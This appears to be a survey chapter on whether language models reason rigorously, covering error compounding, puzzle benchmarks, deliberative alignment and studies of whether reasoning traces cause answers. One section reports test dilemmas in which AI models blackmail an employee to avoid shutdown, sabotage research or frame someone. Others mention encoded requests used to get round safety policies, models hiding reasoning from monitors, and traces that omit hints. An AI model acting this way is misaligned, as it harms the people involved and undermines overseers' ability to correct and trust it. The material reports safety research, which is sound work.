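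Shortening a model's written working has been more successful than removing it. Yu's distilled model used about 18 tokens per problem on GSM8K and scored 7.1%, while Qwen3-8B scored 87.5% within 256 tokens with its reasoning mode off. The comparison is rough because Qwen3 is a much newer model. Still, a few lines of working, which a reader can check, are evidently enough for most of these problems.

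## Following stated rules: algorithms and written policies

A child who has learned long division can divide any new pair of numbers by applying the same method correctly at every step. Language models are often in this position, because a user or developer can supply the rule, whether it is an algorithm for a puzzle or a written policy on which requests to refuse. The model then doesn't have to find a method, which is the hardest part of an olympiad problem, but rigour still depends on applying the rule without mistakes.

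### How small errors add up

Suppose a model performs each step of a procedure correctly with probability p. If its errors are independent and a single one ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a model finishes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length the model can manage at that rate:

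n = ln s / ln p

With s = 0.5, this is the length at which the model is as likely to fail as to succeed.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, −ln p is almost exactly the error rate, 1 − p, so the even-odds length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it raises the even-odds length from 69 steps to 138.

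*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short questions understate progress. It cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete was doubling every seven months. Under the formula, smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step are enough to sustain this doubling.

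The formula assumes that the model never corrects itself. A model that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its even-odds length from 69 steps to 693. Even if checking doubled the work at each step, the model could follow a procedure ten times as long with the same reliability.

### Adding numbers from a list

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test whether real models match the formula. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −40 and "river" is 7, the correct totals are 12, −28 and −21.

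They first tested seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, telling them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of having made no mistakes. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95.5% would have produced the same result. People, by contrast, usually get better at a routine task with practice. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, even though some of the smaller ones could do a single step just as well.

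The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically count again. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100, but they made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose.

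Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models coped better with long texts but were no less susceptible to their own mistakes. Long procedures are therefore harder than they would be if errors were independent, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Telling the models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, where models acted as agents that shop online or carry out household tasks in a text-based world.

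Fine-tuned reasoning did fix this problem, at least on the addition task. With the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models turned on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) may have trained the models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. They also suggest that the models may have approached each turn more or less afresh, because the system deletes the reasoning traces from earlier turns and the new traces did not refer back to earlier answers. This second explanation has some support, because removing the history also helped models that wrote no reasoning. If it is right, the improvement is partly due to the software that manages the conversation.

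In another test, models received many words at once and had to give only the final total. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could not reliably handle more than six words, as expected given the limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. The table shows the largest number of words that each of four reasoning models could handle with at least 80% accuracy, and the accuracy per step that the formula implies.

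| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first and last models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy per step, but GPT-5 could add 18 times as many numbers. The implied accuracies are rough, because a model can correct itself and add numbers in groups instead of one at a time. The companies have since released stronger models, so the table is a better guide to how much small differences in accuracy matter than to how many numbers current models can add.

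### Apple's puzzles

Three months earlier, researchers at Apple had reported what looked like a more fundamental failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another with the help of a spare peg. Only one disc may move at a time, and no disc may rest on a smaller one. A short algorithm works for any number of discs:

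1. Move all but the largest disc to the spare peg, using this same algorithm.
2. Move the largest disc to the target peg.
3. Move the other discs on top of it, using this algorithm again.

Moving n discs takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves, or 2ⁿ − 1 in total. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and twelve take 4,095.

The second puzzle is to swap two groups of checkers by sliding and jumping, and the third is to rearrange stacks of blocks. In the fourth, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

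Shojaee and colleagues tested models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size, and used a simulator to check every move. Models did as well or better on small puzzles with reasoning turned off, but reasoning helped on medium-sized ones. Past a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to practically zero with or without reasoning. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were mostly well below their token limits.

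The simulator could also check the candidate solutions inside Claude's traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late, after several failures. On the hardest puzzles, it never found one and often stuck to an early wrong attempt.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle in the prompts, so the models only had to carry them out. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. This surprised the researchers, who expected finding a method to take much more work than executing one. They saw it as further evidence that the models have trouble following logical steps.

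Compounding errors can explain much of this. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model with a constant 99.9% accuracy per move would solve 77% of puzzles with eight discs, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. On a graph, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although accuracy per move hasn't changed. Compounding errors also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help. As Sinha and colleagues point out, a model that starts with a long run of correct moves evidently has the method already, so its difficulty is in carrying it out.

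A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves before its first error with ten discs, but fewer than 50 with twelve. On the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, it made only about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few river puzzles of this size on the web. If so, Claude was relying more on familiar solutions than on the rules in its prompt, which is a failure of rigour even when the solution is very short.

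### Output limits, tools and newer models

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote, argues that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out very long answers. If a move takes ten tokens, a solution for twelve discs takes about 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that the Apple researchers allowed. A model that predicts it will exceed the limit might sensibly describe the method instead. But the models had already begun to fail at eight discs, which would need only about 2,550 tokens, so output limits explain only the failures on the largest puzzles.

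The comment's criticism of the river puzzle is more damaging. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't get across under these rules, so a model's failure to solve such a puzzle is not an error. The comment also argues that the number of moves measures difficulty poorly. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are long but almost mechanical, while river crossings take few moves but require some search. Shojaee and colleagues themselves caution against using the number of moves to compare difficulty between puzzles.

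Results change considerably when a model can write and run a program, because it no longer has to list thousands of moves itself. With such tools, one model solved a puzzle that it had previously declared impossible, and then solved much larger versions. This is often the best solution in practice, but it shows only that the model knows the algorithm, because the computer carries out the steps reliably. A contract clause is hard to turn into a program, so a model has to apply rules like that itself.

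Sinha and colleagues argue that failures to execute a plan should not count as failures to reason. This is a fair reply to the claim that the models' thinking is an illusion, but it matters less for rigour, because an argument is not rigorous if one step in a thousand breaks its rule, whatever the cause.

Newer models may well have overcome the original problem. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck has said that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have it. His company makes those models, and a remark is weaker evidence than a test with a simulator, but the claim is plausible because GPT-5 was already much better than DeepSeek-R1 at long additions. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's criticism with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and with the open problem that an OpenAI model solved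 in May 2026. Those achievements show that the collapse was not a general barrier to reasoning, but they do not test mechanical execution. A model could write an original proof and still lose track of its place in the 32,767 moves that fifteen discs require.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users can also make rules for the reasoning trace, for example that it should be in French or shorter than 300 words. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, on six kinds of rule, including rules about language, format and length. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of its traces, and compliance was worse on harder problems. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of compliant reasoning helped, but most traces still broke the rules.

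This is unsurprising because developers train these models with rewards for the final answer, which are the same whether the trace is in French or English, so RL doesn't reward following the instruction. Training can teach a rule about the trace when the examples or rewards depend on that rule, as they did for Qwen3's flags that turn reasoning on and off.

Training for reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions about its answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) gave models mathematics problems with extra constraints. Longer reasoning traces often reduced compliance, as did training for reasoning by either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or RL. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested models on over 1,000 prompts from one test and all 541 from IFEval, the instruction-following test on which Qwen3 gained almost nothing from reasoning. Written reasoning helped the models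 satisfy some constraints but made them miss others, possibly by drawing their attention away from the instructions.

A simple remedy would be to have the model copy out the constraints at the end of its trace and check its draft against each one. Nadgir and colleagues found that their models solved equations more accurately when the models rewrote the current equation at every step, and a model can lose track of a constraint from several thousand tokens earlier just as easily as it can an equation.

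### Learning a policy by reasoning about it

An algorithm specifies every step, but a policy requires judgement. A policy on dangerous chemicals might let a model explain why people shouldn't mix two cleaning products but forbid instructions for producing a toxic gas, and many requests will fall somewhere between these. In 2024 Melody Guan and other researchers at OpenAI described a way to train models to reason from such policies, which they called deliberative alignment:

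1. Put the relevant part of the policy in the prompt with a user's request, and have a reasoning model write a trace that applies the policy before it answers.
2. Have a second model, which can also see the policy, score the results, and discard the poor ones.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts, and use SFT to train the model on the remaining requests, traces and answers.
4. Continue with RL, using a judge that can see the policy to score the model's answers.

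The third step trains the policy into the model. Let c be the policy, x the request and y the trace with its answer. The examples come from p(y | c, x), the model's behaviour with the policy in the prompt, and training raises p(y | x), the probability of the same text without it. The traces discuss rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model can predict the traces well only by learning what the policy contains and when each part applies. STaR similarly gave a model the right answer as a hint, then deleted the hint before training. In more conventional safety training, the model sees only requests and acceptable responses and has to infer the rules from them.

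Guan and colleagues also trained a version of the model on plain English requests alone, then tried to get round its policy with requests in other languages and in codes that disguise the wording. It resisted these about as well as a version that had seen such requests in training. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just matching forbidden phrases, because an encoded request shares few words with the training examples. The test was easier than it sounds, though, because the model could already translate and decode, so it only had to apply the policy to the decoded request.

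Some unsafe behaviour survives this training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model and proposes a way to reduce it as the model answers. Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis of their own models.

### Teaching Claude the reasons for its rules

Anthropic tests its models with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can pursue its assigned goal by unethical means. In one, the AI learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail the employee. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

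Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When the model had to act on its own, it apparently fell back on what it had learned as a base model, including from science fiction about AI. They tried several kinds of SFT to fix the problem. The table gives the approximate rate of unethical behaviour after each.

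| Training examples | Millions of tokens | Unethical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| It also reasons about its values | 30 | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 | 1% |
| An AI advises users who face dilemmas | 3 | 1% |

In the first set of examples, the AI always rejected the unethical option, but training on them made surprisingly little difference. To get better examples, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to act openly. They removed these instructions before training, just as Guan and colleagues had removed the policy. In the new examples, the AI still rejected the unethical option but was more likely to explain why.

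The examples of advice resemble the tests least, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses what to do. The researchers produced them by having Claude draft a response and then rewrite it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped the rewriting, the trained model behaved unethically 19% of the time instead of about 1%, so the quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. The explanations appeared in the answers themselves, because the researchers had turned off the separate reasoning trace.

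Training on close copies of the tests also failed to improve scores on broader automated audits, even though it improved the test results. The model trained on advice had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour on those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Similarly, BERT scored almost perfectly on the kind of logic puzzle it had trained on but failed on the other kind.

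Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the test dilemmas. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later RL. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to behave better, so they had done more than memorise the text. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, which suggests they did not apply everything they had learned about Claude to themselves.

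Varying the training exercises helped too. When the researchers added descriptions of tools and more elaborate background instructions to RL exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the request. Anthropic also reports that first teaching a model the content of its written specification improves how it generalises from later alignment training.

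### Why alignment training often stays narrow

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but some of the training they tested hardly did. Their best method used carefully rewritten explanations, and most of the benefit disappeared without the rewriting. If success is that sensitive to the examples, many other attempts would probably fall short.

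The successes may also be narrower than they appear. The advice examples differ from the tests in format but deal with much the same subject, since in both somebody could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The tests covered three kinds of dilemma, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score on them would not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

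Policies are also harder to train on than puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, a simulator can identify the move that broke a rule, and developers can generate as many puzzles as they like. But nobody can list every situation a policy covers. A model has to recognise that a rule is relevant before it can reason from it, and examples in which the dilemma is obvious give it little practice at this.

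## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Three things about a reasoning trace can vary separately: whether the answer is right, whether the trace is a valid derivation, and whether the trace caused the answer. The trace caused the answer if the model would have answered differently after writing something else. A trace can read like an account of how the model reached its answer without having caused it. The bat-and-ball puzzle, where x is the price of the ball in dollars, shows how the three can vary.

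| What the model does | Right answer | Valid trace | Trace caused the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 2x = 0.10 and works out x = 0.05 from that line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers "five cents" but writes the same correct algebra | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remembers "five cents" and writes 2x = 0.20, so x = 0.05 | Yes | No | No |
| Writes 2x = 0.20 and works out x = 0.10 from that line | No | No | Yes |

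It takes an experiment to distinguish a model that uses its written algebra to reach the answer from one that has memorized the answer and writes the same algebra anyway. Judging whether the steps are valid is easier, if the problems are simple enough for a program to check every step.

### Manatees and modular arithmetic

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created such problems by generating them from a known network of quantities. They called the collection iGSM. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give an example with these facts:

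- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The solution is:

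1. Ilea per manatee: 18
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14

A solver has to ignore the walruses and know that ilea and salivary glands are organs. The checking program passes a trace only if each step uses the right quantities, all defined earlier, the arithmetic is correct, and the last step gives the quantity in the question. If step 4 added the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to 18, the trace would fail even though both numbers are 21.

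Ye and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. The models also solved most problems with up to 23 operations with every step valid, and they almost never computed a quantity they didn't need. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. These could usually identify which quantities a solution would need before the model had written any of it. When a model included a needless quantity, the classifiers had often marked it as necessary. Ye and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to reason and plan instead of memorising templates.

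Puduppully and colleagues used the same method with a 124-million-parameter model, but scored answers and traces separately. They tested it on 4,096 problems of each length.

| Operations | Right answers (%) | Right answers with an invalid trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 |

On the longest problems, 750 of the model's 2,376 right answers came with an invalid trace, although the training examples contained none and nothing rewarded the model for writing them. Just over half of those invalid traces had correct arithmetic and no undefined names, so a reader would notice the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

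The model may still have used these traces to reach its answers. In 234 of the 750, it used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value. In another 119, it later multiplied a wrong number by zero. In both cases, calculating correctly from the flawed line would still give the right answer. Most of the other invalid traces had notation errors, such as a capital U for a quantity the model had named u. At 23 operations, the answer was right for 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones, which is expected if the answer usually came from the trace. This correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment, because a confusing problem could cause errors in both the trace and the answer.

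The 31.6% figure also depends on the training run. This model solved 39.7% of the longest problems with a valid trace, while Ye and colleagues reported 76.8% for theirs. Even if their model had answered every remaining problem correctly with an invalid trace, only 23.2% of its right answers would have had invalid traces.

### Traces from the wrong problem

Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training traces in two ways. For some models, they replaced each trace with one from an unrelated problem. For others, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace into an unreadable block and left the remaining sentences alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

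| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% of sentences shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

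The model trained on traces from other problems never wrote a valid trace. In one test problem, each bass had 11 of a certain bone, each shark had the same number of another bone, and the question was how many bones a shark had. The model wrote about canned peas, broth and chicken wings, then correctly answered 11.

The model trained on irrelevant traces scored 82% on familiar problems, but most of those were short. It solved nearly all of those with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15, and on longer ones it did about as well as always answering 0. A model trained without any traces scored 87.6% on the familiar problems, so the irrelevant traces didn't help. Both models evidently worked out short answers internally and failed when a problem needed more steps than their 12 layers could perform.

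Shuffling the first 10% of sentences, which contained about 21% of the tokens, had almost no effect on accuracy. The opening sentences often copy a number from the problem, and the shuffled block still contained the names and numbers, so the model probably lost little that it needed to do the calculation in the rest of the trace. Shuffling 30% of sentences, or about 29% of the tokens, cut accuracy at 15 operations by 24 points. A trace can therefore be useful without being valid as a whole, but the benefit disappears as more of it becomes unreadable.

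The researchers also questioned whether short solutions are evidence of planning. In the training problems, the question was always about the last quantity in the chain of calculations. A model that followed the chain to its end would compute the right quantities without considering the question. To test this, they kept the facts but asked about a different quantity, such as the number of salivary glands per manatee. On problems originally built with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that included needless steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. With more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the needless steps led towards the original last quantity.

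Habit evidently explains some of the apparent planning. But more than 90% of the solutions still had no unnecessary steps after the question changed, so the model did take the question into account. Puduppully and colleagues also didn't repeat the tests of the model's internal activity, which are still the better evidence for planning.

The two studies are compatible. Ye and colleagues showed that a small model can learn a procedure that also works on problems longer than those it was trained on. Puduppully and colleagues showed that a right answer on such problems is weak evidence that the trace is valid, and that some signs of planning may come from the training examples. They did not measure whether a trace caused its answer.

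### Finding a way through mazes

Irrelevant traces did much better in an earlier experiment. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces recorded A\*, a standard search procedure that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps to the goal. A program could replay each trace to check whether it followed the procedure.

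On one type of maze, a model trained only on finished paths solved 10.0% of new examples. A model trained with valid traces solved 79.9%, and one trained with traces from unrelated mazes solved 83.3%. On a second type, the scores were 56.2% with valid traces and 89.1% with unrelated ones. Models trained on unrelated traces never wrote a valid trace.

The models trained on valid traces had the same weakness as those trained on iGSM. When the search was about as long as those in training, 87.9% of right answers had valid traces, but only 51.8% did on the longest searches.

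Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. On the first type of maze, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and nearly all right answers still had valid traces. On the second, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts more valid reasoning only if valid traces lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do. Unrelated traces worked so well here that valid ones may have had little advantage for RL to reinforce.

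Unrelated traces helped with mazes but not with iGSM. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because the unfamiliar mazes mainly had different layouts on the same grid, while longer iGSM problems require more calculations in sequence. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy but swapping all of them didn't. Long traces may also help by giving the model more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content.

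### Rows of dots

The simplest way to test that possibility is to replace the written steps with dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on a task called 3SUM. Given a list such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, the model must say whether three of the items add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In this list, 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. On lists of 12 items, a model that wrote a row of dots before answering was right every time, while one that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, which is about chance.

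Each dot gives the transformer another position at which to calculate. It can add 05 and 75 at one dot and 75 and 22 at another, so its internal activations differ even though the dots look identical to a reader. The next layer can then check for a third item that completes each pair.

Replacing written steps with dots works only when the parts of a calculation can run in parallel. In the manatee problem, writing "21" lets the next pass use that result from its first layer. A dot is the same token whatever the model has just worked out, so it doesn't give the next pass a new result to start from. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with dots still can't solve problems outside TC⁰, the class of problems to which transformers without written steps are limited.

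Learning to use the dots was also difficult. The model learned to do so when half the training examples spelled out sums that it could compute in parallel. Training on dots alone failed, as did training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

Older commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots, but some large models now benefit from them without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on problems such as finding 3y − 79 when x is 51 and y is 2x − 21. Accuracy rose from 31% to 61% when the prompt included dots before the answer, and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, another large open model. The steps in these calculations depend on each other, but there are few enough to fit within the models' layers.

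The researchers translated the internal activity at the dots into likely words and numbers, then had a language model pick out the intermediate values. It recovered 82% to 94% of them across four kinds of task. When the researchers copied the activity at the dots from one problem into another, the second problem's answer shifted towards the first's, though a complete switch was uncommon. Brauer and colleagues found that the calculation was more like an ordinary direct answer spread over many positions than a written derivation. The sensible words in a trace could presumably provide the same extra room for calculation, so their meaning may not explain all of the trace's benefit.

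### Deleting, altering and replacing steps

To find out whether the meaning of a step matters, researchers change the step and see what happens to the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards and measured how much less likely the original answer became. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. The second test can reveal a step that carries the answer by itself but seems unnecessary when other steps contain the same information. The score for a step is

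½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the rest of the trace is intact, and from 0.40 to 0.20 when the rest is altered too. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

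On competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of a model's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Fine-tuning a model on its own shortened traces reduced its average trace on the same kind of problem from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

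Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, the model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers that came before it. nostalgebraist's account gives reason to fear this kind of failure, in which a model writes what a critic would write without using it to correct the answer. Zhao and colleagues could make a model use such a check by adding a learned direction to its internal activity, so the model had the ability even when it wasn't using it.

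However, a useful step can still get a low score. If someone altered a check of the bat-and-ball answer to read "$1.05 + $0.05 = $1.12", a careful reasoner would notice the mistake and still answer five cents. The check would then score low because the answer hadn't changed, even though the reasoner had used good judgement. A check that confirms the answer also leaves it unchanged, although the check might have caught an error on another occasion. The test also made models answer immediately, so they had no chance to respond to the change.

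von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did give them that chance. They interrupted the traces of nine open reasoning models with things like false mathematical facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia, then let the models continue. The models had solved all of the problems before, and they mostly reached the right answer again. But some of these interruptions more than tripled the length of the trace, and recovery often began with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing the earlier reasoning removed many of those phrases and lowered accuracy.

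The text these models had written clearly affected what they wrote next. They withstood damage to that text partly by detecting it, as a careful reasoner should. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that redundancy also helped, because a model could usually recover the answer from other steps when one was changed.

The result is cleaner when every step in a task is necessary and none appears twice. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used chains of made-up facts. Suppose Tarvo's guide is Melk and Melk's rival is Drin, and the question asks for the rival of Tarvo's guide. The model writes "Melk" and then "Drin". In a second run, the researchers changed one fact so that the model wrote "Sorn" instead of "Melk". They then copied the internal activity behind "Sorn" into the first run, where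 the model had written "Melk", without changing the visible text. If the model uses this step, it should now name Sorn's rival.

In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of these replacements produced exactly the predicted answer, compared with 11.3% of replacements at random places. Replacing the original fact in the prompt did so 83% of the time, so 76.9% is close to the highest rate one could expect. In Qwen3-1.7B, the overall rate was 54.8%, falling from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six. The rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length.

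Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tried the usual method of editing the visible text. In Qwen3-4B, this changed the answer as predicted 88.2% of the time, more often than replacing the internal activity did. Editing can therefore overstate how much a model relied on its own step, since the model may just follow the new text. The study used two small models and an artificial task. Still, because the names were made up, the models could not recall the answers from training, and under those conditions most of the larger model's written steps affected its answers.

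### Causes the trace leaves out

A trace can also omit something that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. If hints change 40 answers and 8 of those traces mention the hint, the reveal rate is 20%.

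Brauer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and other researchers that measured how often reasoning models acknowledged using hints in their prompts. The rate was often below 20%, though much higher in some settings. Earlier work by Miles Turpin and others found that models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention biases the researchers had planted in the prompt. Such an explanation may contain only true statements and valid steps, yet give a false impression of why the model chose its answer.

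A model can easily leave a hint out of its trace, because the hint puts the answer in the prompt and the model doesn't need the trace to find it. Brauer and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons and others, who found that models had trouble hiding their reasoning from a monitor when a task required written steps. This agrees with the iGSM results, where a model writing about canned peas could still answer short questions but not long ones. A trace is most likely to reveal a model's reasoning when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it.

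### Should we call it reasoning?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the iGSM and maze studies that used unrelated traces, thinks people should stop treating traces as thoughts. Quanta Magazine reports Kambhampati's working hypothesis that models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, a trace makes a good answer easier to predict, much as mumbling words helps people jog their memory, and the trace's meaning hardly matters.

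That explains the maze results well, and perhaps the dots. It explains the results on long iGSM problems less well, because models needed readable traces to do well on them. On problems with 15 operations, models trained with valid traces scored 98.8%, while those trained without traces scored 24.7%. For long calculations, writing the steps is easier than guessing the answer, as the theory of transformers predicts. This contradicts Kambhampati's argument that describing the steps before giving a solution should also be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

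OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck takes the opposite view, that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Speaking to Quanta, he cited as evidence the reasoning behind the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. A valid proof doesn't establish that the model found its steps as people do. Reasoning models do behave like human reasoners in some ways, including making false starts and recovering from errors.

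Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model can reason without doing it the way people do. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. A model that imitates thinking out loud, tests its ideas and learns from its own output can do this without understanding what it writes. People also learn many procedures by imitation and use them without understanding the principles. Kempt and Lavie accept that simulated reasoning is brittle, lacks common sense and can carry one wrong step through to the conclusion.

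This is a sensible answer to the claim that imitation can never be reasoning. But the definition doesn't require every step to be valid, so a model could satisfy it without reasoning rigorously. Knowing that a trace counts as reasoning therefore doesn't tell a user whether to trust it.

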